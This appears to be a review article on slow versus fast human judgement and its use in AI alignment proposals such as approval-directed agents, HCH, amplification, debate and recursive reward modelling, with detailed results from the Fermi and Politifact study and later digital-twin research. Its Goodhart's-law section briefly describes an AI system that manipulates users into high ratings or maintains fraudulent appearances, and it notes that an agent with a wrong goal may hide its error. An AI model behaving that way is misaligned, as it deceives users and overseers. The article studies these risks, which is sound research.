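# Experiments on slow, deliberative human judgement and its use in AI-assisted reasoning

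## What slow judgement is and why AI researchers want to measure it

A slow judgement is one that a person reaches through extended reasoning, research or discussion. Examples include a jury's verdict, a referee's opinion of a scientific paper after a careful reading, and a fact-checker's finding that a politician's claim is false. A fast judgement is a person's answer to the same question in roughly 30 seconds or less. From about 2014, a small group of AI researchers became interested in how the two relate. Several of their proposals for training AI systems safely depend on what people would conclude if they had much more time or help than anyone can give them in practice.

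In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) set the boundary between fast and slow judgements at 30 seconds. They classified judgements by time and use of outside information, rather than by the mental process involved. This differs from the distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, between intuitive (System 1) and analytical (System 2) thinking. Someone who does a sum in ten seconds has reasoned analytically but still made a fast judgement. Time is easy to measure, but "slow" covers everything from three minutes of estimation to five days of research, and a result at one end of that range may not hold at the other. The time allowed may also overstate the time used, since a person given six minutes may answer after twenty seconds.

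*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, illustrates the difference between quick and slow judgement with Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that he had cut the size of the state's government as governor of Massachusetts. Anyone can guess whether the claim is true, but to be confident, a person has to find the figures, decide what counts as government and compare the right years.

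### Cheap signals and expensive labels

Machine learning systems learn from labels, which are examples paired with the answer the system should give. Clicks, likes and shares provide millions of labels at almost no cost, but most of them record what somebody thought at a glance. Evans and colleagues imagined a student who gets recommendations for video lectures. A recommender trained on clicks and likes will learn to avoid lectures that are inaudible or off-topic, because viewers can reject those at a glance. It will not learn to avoid a lecture that looks excellent but is full of errors, because only a viewer who tracked down the sources would notice them.

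In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 talk, Evans accepted that quick and slow judgement agree most of the time. He argued, however, that a system optimising an easily collected signal may do well at first by the standard of slow judgement, but that the signal and slow judgement will ultimately diverge. Among ordinary lectures, for example, the more attractive ones may well be better. But a system that searches for the most clickable lecture possible will go beyond ordinary lectures, and at the extreme it will find one that attracts clicks without being any good.

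This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a more worrying version. Even if users' reported satisfaction is a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society, a system that maximises reported satisfaction may maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

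The obvious remedy is to collect slow judgements and train on them, but collecting them takes a lot of time. Ought estimated that a single label could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work for one person. To reduce this labour, Evans and colleagues tried to predict slow judgements from fast ones in their Fermi and Politifact study of 2017–2018. They also thought that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgements every second could have superhuman abilities while people could still follow its reasoning.

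### Approval-directed agents and HCH

The proposals that made slow judgement a target for AI begin with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagined a machine called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything, because Arthur only predicts his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a millisecond, and can have assistants, computers and hindsight.

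Christiano preferred this to a machine with a goal of its own because he thought mistakes would do less damage. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from its users. If Hugh is merely apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur acts half-heartedly and somebody notices. But Hugh's judgement also limits Arthur's ability. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which are not always the good ones. Christiano answered that Hugh, given enough hypothetical time, can judge in much finer detail. He might rate each small step in the machine's search for a move, and a system made of billions of well-judged steps could be much cleverer than he is.

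Even an accurate prediction of a slow judgement can also lead to a terrible choice if the rating scale is poorly chosen. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To avoid this, Hugh should either penalise risky behaviour itself or make the penalty for needless caution very small. For example, if staying put earned 0.995 when the bridge was sound and 1 when it was not, its expected rating would be just over 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur would stay put.

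Christiano suggested that the imagined Hugh should think for a few hours. He worried that very long reflection might change Hugh, who might come to care less about the real world or convince himself that he was living in a simulation. A few hours of thinking is close enough to ordinary life that his values and beliefs should not drift far. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* restates the design as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider that action good "upon reflection". Christiano added there that formally defining V requires formal definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

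HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a recursive definition that Christiano first posted in January 2016 to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best way he then knew to specify such judgement, but said that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build the ideal version. An approximation can use a prediction algorithm in place of the perfect imitation, but it can be no more capable than that algorithm, and Christiano did not know whether it would even be as capable.

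A reader commenting on the 2018 repost of *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) objected that the definition probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always asks the machine and repeats what it tells him, any answer satisfies the definition, because the definition only requires the machine's answer to match Hugh's. This circularity disappears if the chain ends with a Hugh who has no machine to consult, and practical versions of the idea do start from a base case like this.

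### Amplification and distillation

Ought's *Factored Cognition* makes HCH concrete with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and during that time you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. These helpers add up to 25 hours of thought. If each of them has 100 helpers too, the second layer alone adds up to 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Amplification means improving a person's judgement in this way, by adding time, helpers or AI assistance. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such a scheme could handle hard reasoning with each helper seeing only a small part of it.

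Distillation is the other half. It means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower process, so that next time the answer comes in one step. Christiano and colleagues joined the two in a loop, with H for the human expert and X for the model in training. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question. H asks a subquestion that would help, X answers it, and this repeats a fixed number of times until H gives a final answer. The system records every decision H made.
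2. A second model, H′, learns from those records to predict H's subquestions and final answers, because human time is expensive.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, gets no useful help and can settle only the easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into easy ones for X to answer, X learns the result, and the process repeats. At each stage, H working with several copies of X does modestly better than X alone, and X learns to match that improved performance. If everything works, the final model approximates the judgement that an exponentially large team of copies of H would reach.

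OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, compared the process to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by training on the results of its own search. An important difference is that AlphaGo Zero had an outside signal to learn from, because the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification has no such signal, and the only definition of a good answer is how the human splits questions and combines the replies.

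Christiano and colleagues used no human judges in their experiments. They trained a model on five toy algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 and working out where an element ends up after repeated shuffles. A hand-written program split each question into simpler ones. For the shuffles, it used the fact that applying a permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times more. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

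So the loop can be stable and need little expert time, but Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can split up the questions they care about. They offered an example instead, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and keep dividing from there. This outline is plausible, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh a cheap system against a reliable one, and no experiment had yet shown that combining the answers would produce a better decision than one person makes by thinking about the whole question.

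### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Amplification relies on the human to find good subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving that job to an opposing AI. In this zero-sum game, two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most useful true information. Both debaters may argue for the same answer, but many later experiments assign the sides, which makes it easier to see whether the honest debater wins.

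Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with two opponents arguing over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without covering every consideration about beaches and weather. The hope is that strong opponents will choose the line that matters. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

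The theoretical case uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only check a short calculation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below an enormous limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob picks again, and after enough rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If the limit is 2 to the power n, this takes about n rounds. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Human judges are not algorithms, and the argument assumes that Bob can always find the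 false count.

Their one formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier, which could see nothing else. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate in which the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

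Part of that gain comes from the format. The classifier alone chose among ten digits, whereas in the debate it only had to pick the likelier of two (though the liar could choose whichever of the nine false digits worked best). A second version let the classifier choose any of the ten digits and counted every wrong guess as a win for the liar. The honest side won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, 15 and 11.5 percentage points better than with random pixels. These differences are a fairer estimate of honesty's advantage. The team also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The team found it extremely hard to lie, but played informally and reported no numbers.

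Irving and colleagues listed their own doubts, most of which concern the judge. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they like its conclusion. If the liar's opening fits what the judge already believes, a single line of rebuttal may not be enough. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that focuses on one piece may miss what they show together. They considered it an open empirical question whether people judge well enough for honesty to win.

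*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate, factored cognition and amplification as closely related. Each reduces a large question to something a person can manage. In amplification, a human or a model of one has to think of the smaller question, while in debate an adversary chooses it, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the one that exposes a flaw. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) used debate as the basis for an outline safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

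Recursive reward modelling is another way to help people judge AI systems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In standard reward modelling, people rate a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains against the reward model. This fails when people cannot tell good behaviour from bad. They suggested first training a system on a task people can rate unaided, then using it to help people rate a second system, which in turn helps them rate a third. For example, to train a system that writes fantasy novels, a user would need to read every draft. Assistants trained earlier could help with simpler tasks, such as summarising the plot, tracking the characters and checking the prose.

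The scheme assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce one. Leike and colleagues noted that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question. It holds again if the system must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to find. This exception matters for experiments because researchers have often used yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest kind to score. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small mistakes in one assistant produce larger ones in the next. A person who splits up an evaluation must also cover every aspect of the result, since the next system may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

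### What has to be true for any of this to work

The 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling made claims that experiments with people as judges could test, but none of the papers reported a formal experiment of this kind.

The most basic assumption is that more time improves judgement. This needs testing because people can spend the extra minutes collecting reasons for what they already thought. If they end up more confident but no more accurate, a system that predicts their slow judgements will also be more confident, but no more accurate, than one that predicts their quick judgements.

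The next claim is that people can recombine the parts. Christiano and colleagues argued that ten copies of a model working together need only do slightly better than one, since any improvement gives the model something to learn from, and they pointed out that human organisations regularly outperform individuals. But errors can accumulate. If an answer depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and no later step catches a mistake, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time. Even the toy tasks showed a milder form of this effect. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each new level than the model had been at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

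Finally, a model has to be able to learn the result. In the toy experiments, X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, so each round improves X only if the help adds more accuracy than the copying loses. Evans and colleagues worried more generally that a model might predict slow judgements well in ordinary cases but badly in demanding ones, or in cases designed to fool it. They therefore wanted models that make confident predictions where they have learned a pattern and uncertain ones elsewhere.

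### How researchers score a judgement

An experimenter first has to decide whether the judgement should match the truth or what a particular person would conclude. In a worked example from his talk, Evans had a fictional Alice assess Romney's claim. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after 320 seconds, and 0% after long research, perhaps five days. A system that predicts Alice's judgement should answer 0%, her final estimate. A system that predicts the truth should answer according to what happened in Massachusetts, so its answer should differ from Alice's if she is mistaken.

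Evans defended the choice to predict Alice's judgement because the judgements he ultimately cared about depend partly on preferences. For example, there is no fact about whether a lecture is useful to a given student apart from what that student would conclude. But a perfect predictor of Alice would reproduce her mistakes as well as her wisdom. An approval-directed agent is designed to work this way, so the quality of slow judgement matters as much as its predictability.

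Whichever target they choose, most researchers in this area ask for probabilities and score them by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the target, averaged over all questions. When the target is what was true (1 for true, 0 for false), this is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, since the gap is always 0.5. Someone who always says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so they have to be right more than 70% of the time to average below 0.25.

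Squaring the error is a sensible choice because it discourages exaggeration. Suppose a person says p on a group of questions where the true share of "yes" is q. Their average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part does not depend on p, so they do best when p equals q. Someone who is right 65% of the time scores about 0.23 if they say 65% each time. If they claim certainty, they score 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. In a pilot for the Fermi and Politifact study, Evans found that extra time made people more accurate about political claims, but their squared error tended to get worse.

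The 0.25 benchmark applies only when the target is a fact. If the target is Alice's own probability, and she usually ends up between 30% and 70%, someone who always predicts 50% will usually score 0.04 or better without knowing anything about her. Scores for predicting a person's judgement therefore can't be compared with scores for predicting facts.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. Ought wrote on its website for collecting judgements that things you call 90% likely should happen "roughly 90% of the time". A calibrated judge can still be useless. If half the answers to a set of questions are yes, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which answers are more likely to be yes. Calibration is therefore better reported with accuracy or squared error than alone.

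Precision and recall measure how well a search finds a few items of interest among many. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 political statements are false, and a system flags 80, of which 60 are false. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the false statements that it found, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Accuracy alone would hide how many false statements a system missed, because a system that flagged nothing would still be 90% accurate. A system can raise its precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, but its recall will fall.

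### What counts as the right answer

All these measures need a ground truth, the answer an experiment treats as correct. Researchers have used several kinds, and much disagreement about results comes from which kind they chose.

The cleanest standard for checking a judgement is an answer that the experimenter knows and the judge cannot see. To study AI systems cleverer than people before any exist, Irving and colleagues recommended giving debaters information that the judge lacks, so that greater knowledge stands in for greater reasoning ability. In the cat-or-dog game, for example, the debaters can see the whole photograph and the judge cannot. Such an experiment shows fairly conclusively whether a procedure leads judges to the right answer on that kind of question. It cannot show that the same procedure would work when the debaters' advantage is skill rather than information. A debater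 can prove that a pixel is green by revealing it, but has no equivalent way to prove a claim when the judge lacks the concepts to follow the argument.

Most questions have no hidden answer to check against, so researchers use an expert's longer judgement instead. The political fact-checks are an example. Evans and colleagues called the verdict of the website Politifact a ground truth, but noted that it is just an especially slow judgement by a specialist. Evans said in his talk that some of those verdicts are wrong. Comparing a quicker or less informed judge with an expert shows how close the judge came to the conclusion that careful work leads to, but not whether that conclusion is correct. If the expert and the judge share a prejudice, it raises the judge's score.

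Checking a judgement against a later outcome avoids this, because whether a forecaster got an election right, for example, is not a matter of opinion. But outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and sometimes there is none to check. Christiano and colleagues estimated that new evidence about the long-term health of transit systems would take ten years to arrive. The city will also build only one of the two designs, so nobody will find out how the other would have done. Luck also affects outcomes. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to something that did not happen may still have judged well, and it takes many such forecasts to tell. Nor can an outcome settle a question of value, such as how much inconvenience a cheaper system is worth.

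The easiest standard to apply is agreement among judges, which needs no expert and no waiting. It does measure something, since if ten careful people give ten different answers, no single answer is much use as a label. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as a defence against weak judges, and this works when errors are independent. Three people who are each right 65% of the time will produce a correct majority about 72% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if 65% of people share the same misconception about a question, a majority of three will be wrong about 72% of the time, and each added judge will make the wrong answer look more secure.

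## 2017–2018: predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Even if a careful judgement takes hours, a model might learn to predict it from many quick judgements and a few slow ones. To test this, Evans and colleagues needed quick and slow judgements from the same people on the same questions, and they found no existing dataset that had both. Film reviews, referees' scores and court verdicts record only the final judgement, without the first impression or the time spent. The team therefore designed two tasks and built a web app, ThinkAgain, to collect the judgements.

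### The Fermi and Politifact tasks

A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough calculation from general knowledge. In the Fermi task, users gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question was whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. $600 is 2,400 quarters, which weigh a little under six grams each, or about 30 pounds in total. Canada covers a little under four million square miles, so the product is roughly 115 million and the statement is true. Few people could work that out in 15 seconds, but many could make progress in three minutes.

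In the Politifact task, users gave the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. One statement was Mark Zaccaria's claim that the congressman James Langevin had voted to spend $3 billion on a jet engine that nobody wanted.

On each Fermi question, a user had 15 seconds for the fast judgement, another 60 seconds to change it (the medium judgement), and then another 180 seconds (the slow judgement). For Politifact the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Users could move on early, and they made the slow judgement at most four and a quarter minutes after first seeing a Fermi question, or eight minutes after first seeing a political claim.

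Evans had first tried the idea in a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, with 250 people and 500 questions per task. People answered each question under four time limits, from 5 to 320 seconds for Fermi and from 20 to 540 seconds for Politifact. The mean of the quickest judgements gave the right answer 59% of the time on Fermi and 56% on Politifact, while the mean of the slowest did so 79% and 65% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51% and 52% of the time. But most people stopped well before their time ran out, and few changed their minds. In the last and longest period, only 6% of Fermi answers and 5% of Politifact answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other.

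The pilot also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of human time between fast and slow judgements. One plan collected 9.8 of the quickest judgements for each slower one, and another collected 2.3. Evans concluded from the results that models benefit when people have time for research and calculation, so a project should not use all its human time on the quickest judgements.

Paying participants created bad incentives. The pilot's bonus depended on squared error, so a worker could answer 50% to everything without reading the questions and still do better than an overconfident worker who tried hard. On the Fermi task, a worker could also look up the answers. Evans and colleagues found it hard to design a payment scheme that would prevent both, so they switched to volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford,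 where Evans worked, advertised the tasks as games with feedback on progress and calibration. Volunteers have less reason to cheat, but they leave when they get bored, and the median user answered only five questions.

The final Fermi dataset held 18,577 judgements by 619 users on 2,379 questions. The Politifact dataset was smaller, with 7,974 judgements by 594 users on 1,769 statements. Only a third of these judgements were slow, an average of about 2.6 per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement. This is very little data for any method that predicts one person's answer from those of similar people.

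### What the algorithms had to predict

Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gave on question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast judgement, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. An algorithm's prediction of it is ĥ(q, u, t). If T is the set of question–user pairs in the test set, the loss is the mean squared error over their slow judgements:

(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]², summed over all (q, u) in T.

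The truth appears nowhere in this formula.

Every fast judgement in the data came with a slow one. The team hid some of the slow judgements to imitate a project that could collect only a few. The "unmasked" training data kept all of them. Light masking removed both the medium and the slow judgement from 60% of question–user pairs, and only the slow one from another 30%. Heavy masking removed both from 90% of pairs and only the slow one from 7%, leaving 3% with a slow judgement.

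A footnote describes another removal, which matters more for interpreting the results. For each slow judgement in the test set, the team deleted the same user's medium judgement on that question from the training data, and deleted the fast judgement with 80% probability, to keep training and test data cleanly separated. The most natural way to predict what Alice will think of a claim after eight minutes is to look at what she thought after 30 seconds, but the algorithms could do this only about one time in five. Otherwise they had to use other people's answers to that question and Alice's answers to other questions. So the study mostly did not test its main idea, and the published results include no score for simply repeating a person's fast judgement.

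Most of the algorithms came from collaborative filtering, which predicts how you will rate a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. K-nearest-neighbours (KNN) finds the users whose past answers most resemble Alice's and averages their answers to the question being predicted. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives each user and each question a short list of numbers, and predicts an answer from how well the two lists match. Both methods ignore the order of the three judgements and treat Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as different users. Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each user and question, but feeds them to a neural network that outputs the whole sequence of judgements. A linear version requires the predicted judgements to lie on a straight line.

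Unlike the other methods, hierarchical Bayesian linear regression does not use the identity of the person answering. It pools everyone's judgements on a question and fits a trend over time.

For comparison, the team scored three predictors that learn little or nothing about individual users or questions. One always predicts 50%. "Clairvoyant" receives the true answers and predicts that every user will give them with full confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" also receives the true answers, but predicts the probability users typically give when the answer is true or when it is false.

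### Results

These are the mean squared errors that Evans and colleagues reported, where lower is better:

| | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
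| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On unmasked data, hierarchical regression did best on both tasks. It scored 0.098 on Fermi, 29% below the error of always guessing 50%, and 0.123 on Politifact, only 10% below. Taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 37 percentage points to 31 on Fermi and from 37 to 35 on Politifact, so even the best algorithm could usually predict a user's final judgement only roughly.

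With 97% of the slow labels masked, the best algorithm still kept about 65% of its advantage over the 50% guess on Fermi and about 70% on Politifact. This could mean that fast labels can make up for missing slow ones, but it would also happen if fast and slow judgements were nearly the same. Some of the differences are also too small to trust. For example, SVD did slightly better on Fermi with heavy masking than with light masking, although it had fewer slow labels to learn from.

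The team had expected the neural methods to do well because they can represent both users and time. On Fermi, they did no better, or barely better, than always predicting 50%, and the method that ignored the user's identity and the question's wording performed best.

### Why the true answers predicted people badly

Clairvoyant had all the right answers and still did far worse than always predicting 50%. Suppose, for example, that a statement is true and four users finish at 60%, 70%, 90% and 20%. Clairvoyant predicts 100% for each of them, so its squared errors are 0.16, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.225. Predicting 50% gives errors of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.075. Predicting the truth beats predicting 50% only for a user who is more than 75% sure of the right answer. Most people are less sure than that, and those who are confidently wrong give Clairvoyant very large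 errors.

Knowing the truth still helps a predictor that allows for hedging. In the example, the four users average 60%, and predicting 60% for everyone reduces the error to 0.065. Clairvoyant Mean works this way, and on Politifact it beat every real algorithm. Evans and colleagues took this to suggest that a language model good at working out what is true could improve the predictions. On Fermi, hierarchical regression beat Clairvoyant Mean when all the slow labels were available, probably because other people's answers indicate how hard a question is as well as which answer is correct.

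Clairvoyant's error is the users' own average Brier score, so it also measures how good their slow judgements were. It was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so on political claims users did barely better than that after up to eight minutes with a search engine.

Users had still learned something. They leaned towards the right answer on average, but were confidently wrong often enough to lose most of the benefit. Let z be the distance of a user's answer from 50%, positive towards the right answer and negative towards the wrong one. The squared error against the truth is (0.5 − z)², or 0.25 − z + z², so the average z is 0.25 plus the average z² minus the average squared error. The average z² is the table's score for always guessing 50%. This gives an average z of 0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216, or about 0.17, for Fermi and about 0.145 for Politifact. On average,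 then, users put about 67% on the right answer in Fermi and 64% or 65% in Politifact.

### What went wrong, and what to do differently

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and spent much of the report explaining why.

Fast and slow judgements were too alike. Slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. Users often started at 50% and moved towards 0% or 100%, while those who started confident tended not to change their answers much. Some of the questions made this almost inevitable. One asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45, is less than 15,000,000. Anyone who knows that Moscow has more than ten million people can see that the answer is no unless the hands nearly touch, so four more minutes of thought add nothing. The team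 recommended tasks that need more thinking and research, and where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer, because people will not keep working if it rarely helps.

The data were too noisy to show differences between users. The team had expected some people to know more science and others more sport. To look for differences in overall skill, they grouped users by their rank on a random half of their answers, then scored the same groups on the other half, since real skill should carry over and luck should not. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of users were all equally good. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a later set of slides about the study, lists the failure to distinguish really good labellers as one of the study's limitations. The remedies are many more answers per person, practice questions, and clearer wording.

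The answers also carried little information. Users chose from 20 possible probabilities, and many gave 95–100% on easy questions and 50–55% on hard ones, which left little individual variation to predict. A number, a category or a written review would reveal more but be harder for a model to predict. Questions of preference would also help, because people can disagree about them without anyone being wrong. The team had started a third game, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers played it.

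Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from their wording. The language models the team tried were hard to train on so little text without overfitting, which is fitting the training examples too closely to work on new ones. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions with mostly fast judgements, or choosing tasks that suit a model already trained on other text. They also suggested recording the steps of deliberation, such as a user's web searches and written reasoning.

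Their experience suggests some rules for anyone who tries again:

1. Check in a pilot that slow judgements beat fast ones by a wide margin, and check it on squared error as well as accuracy. The Politifact pilot failed on squared error.
2. Record how long people actually take. If possible, make them wait. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which some people had to judge whether somebody had broken a rule within four seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Those who waited relied more on the text of the rule.
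3. Collect many answers per person and many people per question, and ask some people the same question twice. Without repeats, nobody can tell a person's settled view from a passing one.
4. Let the model see the person's own fast judgement, and report how well that judgement does alone.
5. Test separately on new slow judgements, new people and new questions. Evans and colleagues drew their test set at random, so the same users and questions could appear in training. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) shows a stricter test, on 30 people and 20 products that were both new to the system, with each person's answers from two survey waves.

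### Language models as predictors of individual people

Language models have since changed one of these problems much more than the others, because they can make a reasonable guess at how people in general will answer a new question. It is a separate question whether they can predict how Alice will differ from everybody else. Researchers have tested this mainly with "digital twins", which are language models given a description of a real person and asked to answer as that person would.

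Early results looked very good. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a standard American social survey, against 0.74 for models given only demographic facts. Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, in this case two weeks later. Another project, Twin-2K-500, surveyed 2,058 Americans on more than 500 questions and reported an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 normalised.

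But a predictor can be highly accurate without any information about the individual. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 6. A predictor that predicts 5 for everyone is always one point off on a scale six points wide, so its accuracy is 0.83.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much of the accuracy was of this kind. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring algorithms, and put the same questions to each person's twin. The twins averaged 0.748 accuracy. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629, so the model had 88% of the twins' advantage over chance without any information about the person. With fourteen demographic facts it scored 0.746, which was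 statistically indistinguishable from its score with the full record of over 500 answers.

The personal information looks more useful when the twins are judged by correlation. For each question, Peng and colleagues measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics only and 0.080 with no personal information. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure just by matching how strongly most people agree with each statement.

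*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a simpler predictor, the average of other people's answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The result was similar in 2018, when the best-performing method pooled everybody's answers and ignored the user. But the average can only be used if other people have already answered the question, so a language model may be the best available source for a new one. Across 133 questions, the models' average answers correlated at 0.774 with the human averages.

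Ahn and colleagues then asked whether the rest could be predicted at all. In Twin-2K-500, unlike in the Fermi and Politifact data, the same people had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer departed from the average and found that 61% of the variance in these departures was stable between the two occasions. The remaining 39% was noise, which no predictor could have captured. Only about 6 of the 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 55 came from people's particular views on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but disliking coriander. The language model captured about a tenth of those 55 points.

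Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 on the Peng data. Fine-tuning two models on human answers made the spread of their predictions more human-like in one dataset, but made both worse at predicting particular people. The records contained more information than the models used. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9.0% of the departures from the average in the Peng data and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression could also learn from other people's answers to each question.

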